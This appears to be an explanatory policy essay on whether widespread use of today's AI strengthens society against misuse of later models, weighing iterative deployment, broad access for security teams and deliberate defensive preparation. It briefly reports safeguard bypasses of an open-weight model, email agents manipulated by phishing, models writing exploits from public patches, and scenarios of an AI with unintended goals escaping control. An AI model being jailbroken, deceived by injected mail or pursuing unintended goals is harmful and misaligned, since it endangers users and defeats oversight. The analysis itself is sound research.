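# Does broad adoption of today's AI make society more resilient to future AI misuse?

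## What the claim says and how it could be tested

People in AI policy disagree about whether broad adoption of today's artificial intelligence makes society more resilient to the misuse of later, stronger AI. General-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, can write software, explain biology and draft persuasive letters for almost anyone who asks, including criminals. Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause harm, as distinct from an AI system acting against its users' wishes. Resilience means society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from harm once a dangerous capability is available. The question arises because frontier models, the most capable at a given time, keep improving, so a society that copes with the misuse of this year's models may not cope with the misuse of the next generation's.

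Three positions dominate the argument. The first is that using AI prepares society for later models. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends "iterative deployment", releasing steadily better models in steps, because it gives society time to adapt, so that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The second is that societies must build their defences deliberately. Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that they should do so during an "adaptation buffer", the time between the first sign of a dangerous capability in frontier models and its wide availability. The third is that governments and developers should keep dangerous models out of general reach, because wide availability would give catastrophic tools to attackers whom society cannot reliably stop. Toner rejects this position and attributes its clearest form to Dan Hendrycks,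 Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang.

### Availability, adoption and spending on resilience

People on all sides tend to conflate availability, adoption and diffusion, which can change independently. Availability is who can obtain and run a model, whether or not they use it. A company can change it in an afternoon by opening a service to the public or publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Adoption is actual, regular use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines it in its glossary as the point when people or organisations start using a technology in their operations or daily practices. For an organisation, that usually involves budgets, training and changed routines. Diffusion is the spread of a technology, or of a protective measure, through a population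 over time.

In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat access to a system, its spread, and its integration into other systems as separate influences on whether AI does more for attack or for defence. A community can be exposed to AI but have hardly adopted it. They point out that people with poor internet service or little technical knowledge may receive AI-generated content without being able to use AI to protect themselves.

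The distinction matters because an attacker can cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. A lone fraudster needs only a working model and an evening, while a hospital that wants to defend itself with the same model needs a contract, someone to install it and staff who know how to respond to its warnings.

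Spending on resilience is also distinct from adoption. It pays for things such as screening of DNA orders, offline backups or security staff for a water utility, and much of it would be worth buying even if nobody in the country used chatbots. Wojciech Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, reports that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for this purpose. He compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which people use across most of the economy and improve for decades, and concludes that "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." Spending on resilience remains small compared with investment in the industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets a British programme of resilience grants worth up to £4 million against $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. It suggests that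 each party has grounds to underinvest because everyone shares the benefits of resilience. Adoption can therefore grow quickly without any increase in spending on protection. If a country does both and then suffers little harm, the outcome alone does not show which of the two was responsible.

### From use to protection

The claim depends on a series of steps. People and organisations use today's AI and learn what it can do and where it fails. Security teams acquire AI tools and learn to run them. Banks, schools, courts and regulators adjust their procedures. When someone later tries to misuse a stronger model, these lessons, tools and procedures reduce the harm. Any of these steps can fail. For example, someone may use a chatbot daily to polish letters without learning anything about spotting a forged one, or may learn a way to spot forgeries that stops working with the next model.

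A simple piece of accounting gives "reduce the harm" a definite meaning:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × average damage per success

Because the factors multiply, a loss on one can cancel a gain on another. If cheap AI triples the number of attempts, defenders who halve the success rate and cut the damage per success by a third leave the total harm unchanged. The calculation also has to be done separately for each kind of attack, since an average over a million petty frauds and one assault on a power grid describes neither. The factors also affect each other, because fewer people try when fewer attempts succeed.

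Fraudulent emails show how AI can push each factor in either direction. A convincing "spear-phishing" email, written for one recipient using facts about that person, used to take a skilled writer's time. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) compared four kinds of email on human subjects. Among recipients, 12% clicked the link in a control email, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human editing. The model did no better than the experts, so it mainly made expert work cheaper, which encourages more attempts.

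Real fraudsters seem to have been slow to exploit this. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) sampled 6,000 emails from a widely used anti-phishing database and classed 3,937 of them as targeted. These scored 8.6% on personalisation, compared with 75 to 92% for emails written by language models. The gap may be slightly misleading, because criminals may have used AI for some of the more recent emails in the database, and the database only includes reported fraud, so it misses emails that nobody noticed were fraudulent.

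The availability of AI pushes fraud attempts up, but adoption can reduce them if a provider with many customers learns to recognise the fraudsters among them and closes their accounts. OpenAI lists understanding threats from real-world use among its reasons for releasing models in steps. Closing accounts does not stop fraudsters who run a model on their own computers.

Adoption can also lower an attack's chance of success. An office worker who has watched a chatbot draft a flawless letter has reason to stop treating good prose as a sign of honesty, and AI filters can catch messages that older filters let through. But the same office may let an AI agent, a system that acts with little human oversight, handle its email. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) reports that email agents failed on more than 97% of phishing messages when researchers had tuned the agents' standing instructions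 to make them fail. People fail in roughly 9 to 20% of cases in controlled simulations. The comparison is unfair because it sets a worst case for agents against a typical case for people. Still, a firm that replaced an ordinary clerk with an agent configured that badly would multiply its phishing risk about fivefold or more.

It is equally unclear whether adoption would increase or reduce the damage from each successful attack. Payment-monitoring software may flag an unusual transfer in time for the bank to freeze it. But an AI agent authorized to pay invoices and open customer files gives an attacker who deceives it access to more money and records than a deceived clerk would.

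Whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more is usually called the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it compared how much each side had to invest to win. A favourable balance can therefore protect companies only if they invest in defence, because an attacker who spends a little will beat a defender who spends nothing. Corsi and colleagues stress that the same system can favour attack in one field and defence in another, so a reassuring result about email fraud would not establish whether defenders have the advantage against engineered pathogens.

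### Adaptation at a given level of diffusion

Much later work on AI resilience draws on the framework that Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues set out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They describe the path to harm in five steps: someone develops a capability, it diffuses, someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. They call measures aimed at the first two steps, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or releasing it in stages, capability-modifying. Adaptation covers everything that society can change at the later steps. They compare this division to climate policy, which involves both cutting emissions and coping with the warming that happens anyway.

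They sort adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy, and illustrate each with a criminal who uses AI-written emails to steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For example, the company could hide its employees' contact details, or the state could make punishment a credible threat. Defence makes the emails that arrive less likely to work, through staff training, automatic warnings and a rule that only a few people can open sensitive files, and then only with a colleague's approval. Remedy limits the damage from a successful theft, which the company might do by planting false documents on its servers beforehand. In the accounting above, avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence the chance of success and remedy the damage.

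To keep doing this, a society has to run a three-step cycle. It identifies and assesses the risks, does the same for possible responses, then puts the chosen responses into practice and measures whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to run this cycle effectively. They doubt that societies will run it quickly enough without help. Societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking, for example, even after those harms were widely understood.

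Bernardi and colleagues' framework does not support the claim that broad adoption makes society more resilient, because its central definition holds adoption fixed. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the expected negative impacts "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI ...". It therefore covers how greater resilience would reduce the harm a later model causes if today's adoption stayed the same. The claim about broad adoption adds two propositions, that adoption itself increases resilience and that this gain outweighs whatever adoption adds directly to the later harm, for example through badly configured email agents.

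Where the paper does connect adoption and adaptation, it mostly describes adaptation making it safer to let AI spread, not adoption making society more resilient. It does leave one way adoption could help. The first step of the cycle draws on information about incidents and how people use AI, and some of that information exists only after deployment. The second and third steps still need somebody to choose a response, pay for it and carry it out. The paper accepts that some adaptation arises spontaneously, but says it usually benefits from deliberate effort. For example, British pedestrian deaths fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because pedestrians grew more careful.

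*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites the framework, comes closer to the claim. It treats work on the cyberthreats that followed Anthropic's Mythos model as crucial preparation for the next generations of such threats. This is learning by doing, but through security work, which is much narrower than everyday use.

### The comparison a fair test needs

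An ideal test would expose several copies of the same society to the same attackers using the same future models. The copies would differ only in how they had adopted today's AI: slowly, quickly, or with defenders getting access first. Spending on resilience would have to be equal across the copies or vary independently of adoption. If the fast copy suffered less harm than the slow one, that would support the view that using AI prepares society for later misuse. If the defenders-first copy suffered the least, that would suggest that who adopts AI matters more than how many people do. If the slow copy did best, the case for restricting access would be stronger.

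No study has this design, and none could have it in full, because the future models do not exist yet and there is only one world to observe. Comparing countries is a poor substitute for comparing copies of the world. Attackers cross borders and everyone runs much the same software, so one country's adoption affects another's risk. Early adopters also tend to be richer and to have better security staff, which would make adoption look protective even if it did nothing. The most serious attacks are so rare that years without one are weak evidence of resilience. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a companion essay to the framework, acknowledges that neither supporters of free release nor supporters of restriction have a strong empirical case.

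Even the outcome, resilience, is hard to measure. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposed scoring countries on their vulnerability, their capacity to cope with a shock and their capacity to adapt over the longer run. The researchers considered defining vulnerability as the harm that would occur if society made no meaningful response, which is close to what a fair test requires. They rejected this definition because, though precise, it was too difficult to put into practice. Their proposed indicators include how widely organisations install security updates and the number of people using the programming platform GitHub, as a stand-in for the supply of security professionals. A trial on Australia produced useful suggestions, such as larger medical stockpiles, but the researchers could not tell whether the country's resilience was adequate because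 they had no baseline or comparable scores for other countries.

That leaves evidence on individual steps in the chain. Bernardi and colleagues recommend controlled trials and natural experiments for judging individual measures. For example, an employer could give half its staff an AI assistant, send everyone mock fraud emails a few months later, and compare how many people in each group clicked. It could then repeat the test with emails written by a newer model to see whether any benefit had lasted.

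*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested AI agents at attacking and defending computers in live hacking competitions. When a defence counted as successful only if the defender also kept its services running, the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant. This is evidence against an automatic advantage for attackers, but it does not prove that the two sides were equally matched, and both had an AI agent, which a small hospital may lack.

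Historical cases can also help test the claim, if one accounts for what else was changing. Road deaths rose with the number of motor vehicles for much of the twentieth century, then began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall to seatbelts, airbags, crumple zones, enforced speed limits and a change in attitudes to drink-driving, so the two trends alone do not show that societies adapt to cars just by using them.

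## The case that wide use builds resilience

The history of the car also offers something to people who think that wide use builds resilience. Engineers and lawmakers needed years of ordinary driving to find out how people crashed, and so which protections to require. The same reasoning about AI has four premises:

1. When many people use each new model, its harms come to light early, while models are still too weak to do great damage.
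2. People and institutions learn to cope with AI mainly by using it, because forecasts and laboratory tests miss much of what happens in practice.
3. A large and varied population of defenders finds more protective uses for a model than the few whom a developer or government would select.
4. Society absorbs a series of small increases in capability more easily than one large jump.

If all four are true, releasing models to the public in small steps prepares society better for the next model than holding them back would. The argument also depends on lessons from a weak model remaining useful against a strong one. OpenAI, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later systems, though it was discussing how to make models behave as intended, not how to stop criminals.

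### OpenAI and iterative deployment

OpenAI came to this argument after it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator that is primitive by today's standards, in 2019 for fear of malicious uses. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, calls that worry misplaced in retrospect and says the episode led the company to discover iterative deployment. Because GPT-2 could not do serious damage, it is a good example of learning while little is at stake, but poor evidence about releasing a more dangerous model.

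OpenAI explained its reasoning in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), where AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wanted to deploy weaker systems first to minimise situations in which society has "one shot to get it right". It argued that a gradual transition would give people, policymakers and institutions time to experience the technology's benefits and drawbacks, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. Planning without that experience was very difficult, it added, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. OpenAI also said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, for example because deployment was empowering malicious actors.

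By 2025 OpenAI had explicitly tied the argument to how AI progresses. If a world-changing system arrives in a single leap, the company reasoned, people can only rehearse for it, and they should treat today's systems with more caution than their apparent power deserves. If it arrives as one of a series of steadily more useful systems, each system is practice for the next. OpenAI had moved from the first view to the second. It still foresaw models whose risks might outweigh their benefits, and suggested limiting those models to trusted users, or releasing the tools and technologies they had developed but not the models themselves.

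The most sweeping statement came in November 2025, when OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* said that AI at around the capability of the time "should diffuse everywhere", with almost no additional regulation. But it also called for an "AI resilience ecosystem", modelled on the cybersecurity field that people built as the internet grew. That field included encryption protocols, technical standards, monitoring systems and emergency response teams, all of which people had to design and staff. Together, these reduced the risk to a level that society could live with.

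Altman's principles, published in April 2026, keep both elements. They describe resilience work as an expansion of iterative deployment, in which society has to contend with each level of capability and work out how to integrate it. Their examples are countermeasures that work against any pathogen and the rapid use of AI to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. Neither is a by-product of ordinary people using chatbots. Altman also imagines periods in which OpenAI would have to empower users less to make society more resilient, a trade-off that would not arise if empowering users always increased resilience.

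Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in a 2026 essay that learning "happens through use". In line with that view, the resilience section of the company's June 2026 public policy agenda supports AI literacy in schools, training for workers and programmes that help small businesses adopt AI (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI also calls for teacher training and protected time for it, so it evidently does not expect people to learn from access alone. Most of these measures would help people work and study with AI. They might also make people warier of forged messages or cloned voices, but the agenda cites no measurement of such an effect.

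For cybersecurity tools, the same agenda calls for governments to expand "trusted access", which is narrower than access for everyone. OpenAI's later statements go further toward limiting access. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Given suitable tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. OpenAI concluded that such a model needed stronger safeguards. By October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* was urging governments to use a limited "defender's window" before advanced offensive capabilities became widely available.

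OpenAI, the best-known advocate of iterative deployment, therefore no longer applies it in the same way to every capability. Sam Altman has drawn a similar line in public, excluding catastrophic risks from the harms he says the world should accept (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That exclusion follows from the argument for iterative deployment, because a society can learn from a wave of fraud and do better next time, but an early harm that kills millions of people is too severe to accept for the sake of a lesson. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, considers the need for defensive AI the strongest argument for training smarter models quickly, but warns against letting it become "an excuse for recklessness" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

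OpenAI also earns money when more people use AI. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that the principles also serve to justify the company's business decisions. This doesn't make the argument wrong, but it is a reason to give OpenAI's own statements little weight as evidence. They explain why wide use might build resilience, but none measures whether it has.

### Saxe's case for giving security teams broad access

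In *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, Joshua Saxe argues from long experience in the security industry and has no AI model to sell. The essay dates from June 2026, just after the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models.

Saxe starts with how poor computer security already was. Companies often hire penetration testers to attack their own networks, and in Saxe's experience these testers succeeded alarmingly often. Organisations have accumulated so many old weaknesses that their security staff have time only for the most obvious. Attackers who can already break in when they choose gain little from one more way in, but defenders are short of labour, which AI could supply. Saxe hopes that every human security engineer will eventually have a hundred AI agents finding and fixing bugs, spotting badly configured systems and helping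 people to repair them.

Somebody has to build systems around a frontier model to turn its abilities into reliable defensive work, and Saxe does not think that a few chosen partners can do enough of this. He looks to junior and senior engineers in thousands of corporate security teams, open-source enthusiasts, hackers who attend the DEF CON conference, and academics. An earlier generation of graduate students and professors did the foundational work on several of today's automated security tools. When a developer makes a model refuse security questions, or passes them to a weaker model, it obstructs these people too.

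This is the most concrete version of the premise about many defenders. It is a persuasive argument that many people need access, but a less persuasive one for anonymous access. A provider could verify thousands of corporate security teams and still turn away unknown customers, although that would exclude many of the students and hobbyists Saxe is counting on.

Saxe also proposes a test of whether attackers have been held back by a shortage of new ways into systems, such as "zero-days" (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched). If they had been, Saxe argues, AI should have caused a surge in breaches by June 2026, but none had appeared. Many intrusions go unnoticed, but intruders who stay in a network long enough to achieve anything are occasionally seen, so a large increase in hidden attacks should have produced a visible increase too.

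This reasoning is valid only if AI had by then given attackers many more flaws to exploit. Otherwise, there may have been no surge because attackers were still short of flaws. That was plausible in June 2026, because Anthropic had finished a first version of Mythos by February but had still not released it to the public, so ordinary criminals had not been able to use it. In *Locked Down*, Anton Leicht admits to being tempted to argue for broad diffusion on the ground that it has not yet caused visible harm, but calls this dishonest because malicious actors and less secure developers do not yet have models above the dangerous threshold and in time will.

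Penetration testers are skilled, so their success shows that skilled attackers rarely need help, but not how many unskilled people would attack if a model supplied the skill. Expected harm depends on the number of attempts, their chance of success and the damage they do. Saxe's evidence concerns the chance of success, which was already high, while cheap AI may matter more by increasing the number of attempts. The argument is also about breaking into networks. One reader of the essay asked whether it held for social engineering, in which attackers deceive people instead of exploiting software, and called that field harder to measure.

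Saxe would support locking down a frontier model if the evidence came to favour it. The AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026 are the first serious occasion to reassess whether it does.

### Fuzzers, Metasploit and encryption

Supporters of wide access often cite earlier security technologies that alarmed people and then became ordinary. Saxe names fuzzing, the penetration-testing tool Metasploit, the security-testing operating system Kali Linux and the encryption dispute of the 1990s. According to Saxe, people raised the same fear in each case, and the view that these dual-use tools benefit defenders prevailed because it was correct. Saxe gives no figures for these cases, which differ in ways that matter for AI.

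Fuzzers are the closest precedent for AI's ability to find software flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program malformed input until it breaks, which often exposes a vulnerability. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that fuzzers and similar tools have been "superhuman" at this for years and that anyone can download them. Defenders nevertheless made them core tools; they had deeper access to the systems they were testing, and the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask why language models' additional abilities should call for extraordinary restrictions if society has already absorbed such tools.

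One answer is that a fuzzer does only the first stage of an attack. It typically produces a crash, and a skilled person then has to decide whether the crash is useful and write an exploit. OpenAI describes Astra as doing both stages. Fuzzers show that free flaw-finding tools need not give attackers a lasting advantage where defenders have the money and access to use them well. They are weaker evidence about tools that also do the expert's part, or about a hospital that cannot inspect the software it buys and has to wait for the maker's patch.

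Metasploit comes closer to this worry, since it packages working exploits that a user can launch without writing them. Security teams run it against their own networks to prove that a weakness is dangerous and needs fixing, so defenders can get real value from a tool that attackers can also use. Finding out whether defenders gained more than attackers would require a comparison with a world that never had Metasploit. The tool also deals mainly in flaws that are already public, so an organisation that installs updates promptly can block most of its exploits, but prompt updating doesn't protect against a flaw that an AI model has only just found.

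The encryption dispute is mainly a lesson about the harm restrictions can do. The US government feared that encryption would let criminals hide their communications from the police. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, it imposed export controls, proposed compulsory "backdoors" that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Evans (2026) likens the restrictions on Anthropic's models to those of that period, when the United States also banned exports of a PowerMac computer.

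But encryption gives everyone who adopts it some privacy immediately, whether or not they understand it, while a model that finds flaws protects nobody until somebody fixes them. The encryption dispute is therefore better evidence for spreading defensive tools than for spreading tools that can also attack. Kapoor and Narayanan also mention that after the invention of dynamite, widespread terrorism helped bring about more government surveillance. A society may therefore adapt to a dangerous technology by giving up some liberty.

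Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that even the successful transitions "were not smooth or painless". For a brief period the internet completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and self-spreading programs called worms did billions of dollars of damage. Kapoor and Narayanan think it plausible that government action to improve cybersecurity would have reduced the harm. Payments to people who reported flaws, better browsers and operating systems, automated testing and better patching eventually helped. They expect AI to be hard on schools, hospitals and power grids in the same way, and say that the efforts needed to protect them "are not automatic".

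The precedents thus support a weaker claim than Saxe's. Societies have coped with the open spread of powerful security tools, after a painful period and with a good deal of paid work. They could also recover from the harm done in that period, since a shopping site that goes down can be restored the next day, but deaths from an engineered pathogen would be irreversible.

### The costs of delaying public release

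*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a recommendation similar to Saxe's, but out of a very different concern. The essay was published in mid-2026 in AI Futures Notes, a newsletter from the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI escapes human control. Its author worries less about criminals than about an AI system, or a small group of people controlling one, seizing power.

The author argues that this danger arises before any public release. A company first uses a new AI internally to help develop a more capable successor. If the internal system has goals that its developers did not intend, it can pass them on before outsiders have seen either system. Delaying public release does nothing to prevent this. It also widens the gap between the company's AI and everyone else's, leaving the public, officials and outside researchers with less understanding of what is happening and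 weaker tools for responding. The author therefore advises against delaying public deployment unless developers also slow development and internal use, and thinks that giving a model only to selected partners would miss most of the benefit.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has made a related argument, defending wide access as a "balance of power". Open Forum's *Balance of terror* attacks this as a reckless push to undermine safeguards. Worries about concentrated power can be a good reason for wide access, but they are separate from the case that it builds resilience, because spreading AI widely might keep any one company from dominating and still increase fraud.

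The essay in AI Futures Notes argues that the effect of delaying a model's release on the risk of misuse by people depends on the time frame. Holding back the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe probably reduces the risk over the following weeks and months, although the author thought that models at the level of Mythos posed little such risk. In the medium term the effect is unclear, because public release reveals the dangers and lets a wider range of defenders prepare. In the long term delay is probably harmful, though the author does not consider this conclusive. The worst weapons may by then be new technologies invented by superintelligent systems, in which case particular defences against today's biological or computer attacks would matter less than whether society had handled the arrival of AI well in general.

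The long-term verdict matters most for resilience but is the hardest to check, because it depends on technologies that nobody can yet describe. The author is "far from confident" about the policy conclusion and gives several considerations against it. Public models may speed up AI development by letting rivals use them for research or train on their outputs. Biology probably favours attackers more than computer security does, but developers can make models refuse dangerous biological requests without hampering defenders much. The best protection against misuse might even be to keep public models permanently well behind internal ones, so that defenders always have a large lead. The author objects that this would be expensive and take great discipline, and that if the discipline failed, society would face a sudden jump in public capability for which it had not prepared.

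A calculation with invented numbers shows when a sudden jump in public capability does more harm than a series of steps. In this example, AI capability rises by one unit in each of four periods, and defences improve only in response to models that people can use. The harm in each period equals the square of the gap between public capability and defences, so large gaps are disproportionately harmful. If the developer releases each improvement as it arrives and defences catch up fully between releases, the gap is 1 in every period and the total harm is 4. If the developer withholds everything until the fourth period, the gap is 0 for three periods and then 4, and the total harm is 16.

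Gradual release does worse if defences never catch up, because the gaps are then 1, 2, 3 and 4, and their squares total 30. If defences close half the gap between releases, the total falls to just under 10 and gradual release does better again. The premise about small steps therefore depends on how fast defences improve compared with how fast new models appear.

Two people connected with OpenAI give reasons to expect trouble on this point. Zaremba says speed is the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies, noting that society took millennia to become resilient to fire. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Silent Consensus* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, expects each new dual-use capability to set off its own urgent project to use it for good before malicious actors use it for harm. He expects these projects to overlap, so defenders would start on the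 next gap before closing the last one.

The calculation also understates the benefits of delay because it assumes that nobody prepares while the developer waits. If defenders used the three quiet periods to halve the gap they would face on release, from 4 to 2, the total harm would fall from 16 to 4. This would match the best result for gradual release without giving the public access to the models in the meantime.

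## The case for equipping defenders on purpose and in advance

Defenders can use a delay well only if they know what is coming and someone pays them to prepare for it. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, the security researchers Shaun Ee and Jam Kraprayoon, and Kapoor and Narayanan all start from this premise. They expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available whatever governments do, and they want organised work on defences to begin first.

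### Why restriction only buys time

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry about catastrophic misuse, so they want governments to track advanced chips, lock down the weights of models that could be misused and require safeguards. Toner shares their worry and is open to each of these measures, but doubts that they can keep a capability away from criminals indefinitely, because the cost of a given AI capability falls over time.

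Training the best model gets more expensive over time. But once a developer has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly as chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods. The leading developers use the same improvements to train more capable models. Suppose, with invented figures, that the first model able to do something dangerous costs $100 million to train and that the cost of matching it halves every six months. Matching it would cost about $6 million after two years and about $100,000 after five.

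To limit who can train the very best models, a government can watch a small number of enormous computing clusters. But stopping novices from hacking the power grid means restricting a fixed level of capability, which more people can afford every year. Toner says that a task that needed a world-class cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned enough soil.

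Some people reply that the frontier is what matters, because defenders with the newest model can beat attackers with an older one. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases. The argument is most plausible for a cloud company that runs the newest model against its own systems every day. A water utility with ten-year-old software gets no protection from a better model it does not use.

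In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan draw a similar conclusion from the history of nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation required a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs depend on enriched uranium. AI has no similar physical bottleneck, and its core techniques are well known. They argue that to control its spread, governments would need to license models and restrict open-weight ones, and that a breakthrough that lowered the cost of training could still make these controls ineffective. Such a breakthrough would also leave defenders less time to prepare.

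### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models largely determine how long that time is, since their developers cannot recall them. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, June 2026) estimated from past trends that these models lag the frontier by about eight months. Most newer estimates are shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared the release of each major open-weight model with the date when a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score on a general index. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind at launch. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in December 2026, was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that models can handle.

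Open-weight models' lag in hacking ability matters more here than their lag in general ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that two recent open-weight models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, tested one of the two, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 matched a model about four months older on cybersecurity and one about six months older overall.

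Models with similar average scores may differ more on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, it could not complete the most difficult levels of exploit development.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how quickly a dangerous capability can spread. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing. Four months later, in August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has strong abilities of the same kind. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests.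 They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in presenting its own caution as justified.

An independent comparison broadly supports their account of the model's abilities. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 scored 160 on a cybersecurity index, just below Mythos Preview's 165, although some scores on the index come from only a few tests. Writing in October, they describe the model as six to seven months behind, but attackers could download it from August, when it was four or five months behind the closed models with similar scores. Eight months now looks optimistic for planning defences against AI hacking.

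### The adaptation buffer as an inequality

A defence is ready before the adaptation buffer runs out if

warning time + lag > time to build + time to distribute + time to install

Warning time runs from the first clear forecast of a dangerous capability to the first frontier model that has it. The lag runs from then until the capability is widely available.

The table below applies the inequality to a new defensive tool, using the eight-month lag that Ee and Kraprayoon cite. The other times are invented for illustration. Experts give two months' warning, a security company needs four months to build the tool and two to distribute it, and customers differ only in how long they take to install it.

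| | Large bank | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Time available (2 + 8) | 10 months | 10 months |
| Time to install | 1 month | 8 months |
| Total time needed | 7 months | 14 months |
| Result with an eight-month lag | 3 months early | 4 months late |
| Result with a four-month lag | 1 month late | 8 months late |

Holding back open-weight models for more than four extra months would protect the utility, if anyone could do it. Sending engineers to cut the utility's installation time from eight months to three would also protect it. But if open-weight models lagged by only four months, even the bank would be too late, and sending engineers would not be enough on its own to protect the utility.

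Toner suggests lengthening the buffer in two ways. Modest restrictions, such as the current practice of keeping the newest models private for a while, increase the lag, and better forecasting gives more warning. For example, AI companies run trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. Toner thought such evidence had already started the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens.

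The inequality is a simplification. Organisations install a defence at different times, so a buffer too short for some still protects others. Extra warning also helps some defences more than others. A tool that relies on a new frontier model cannot be finished before the model exists, but a utility can make offline backups and rehearse a recovery plan immediately. Toner's suggestions include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face and planning for economy-wide recovery. Installation needs particular attention because attackers can study a published fix to learn what it repairs. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this before Firefox users received the update.

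Toner acknowledges that the strategy could fail. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, and then there would be no lag. If several new threats arrived within a few years, alongside economic and political turmoil, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She argues that preparation is a better use of effort than indefinite restriction, even if both might fail.

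### Differential access

Ee and Kraprayoon offer the most detailed plan for using the buffer. In 2025 they coined the term "differential access" for shaping access to AI so that defenders gain more than attackers. This involves keeping dangerous capabilities from attackers and getting usable tools to defenders. In their view, Anthropic and OpenAI had focused on who may use their models, and neither had a concrete strategy for turning access into protection for the organisations that needed it most.

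They take as their model Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated the development of Covid-19 vaccines, and propose a government-backed equivalent for cyberdefence. It would have three tasks:

- **Triage** means choosing whom to help first. One approach favours companies with many customers, such as cloud and security providers, because improving their tools protects thousands of organisations at once. Another favours systems whose failure would do the most damage, such as energy, water, transport and communications, or software on which many sectors rely. Ee and Kraprayoon consider the official American category of "critical infrastructure" too broad to guide these choices, since it includes shopping malls.
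- **Translation** means turning a model's abilities into a tool that works in a particular setting. National laboratories could build "digital twins", software replicas of the control systems at a water plant, so that developers could test a tool without endangering the supply. An American programme called UPGRADE is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems.
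- **Distribution** means getting the finished tools into use. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest paying engineers to work inside organisations that cannot install the tools themselves, possibly through a national service programme.

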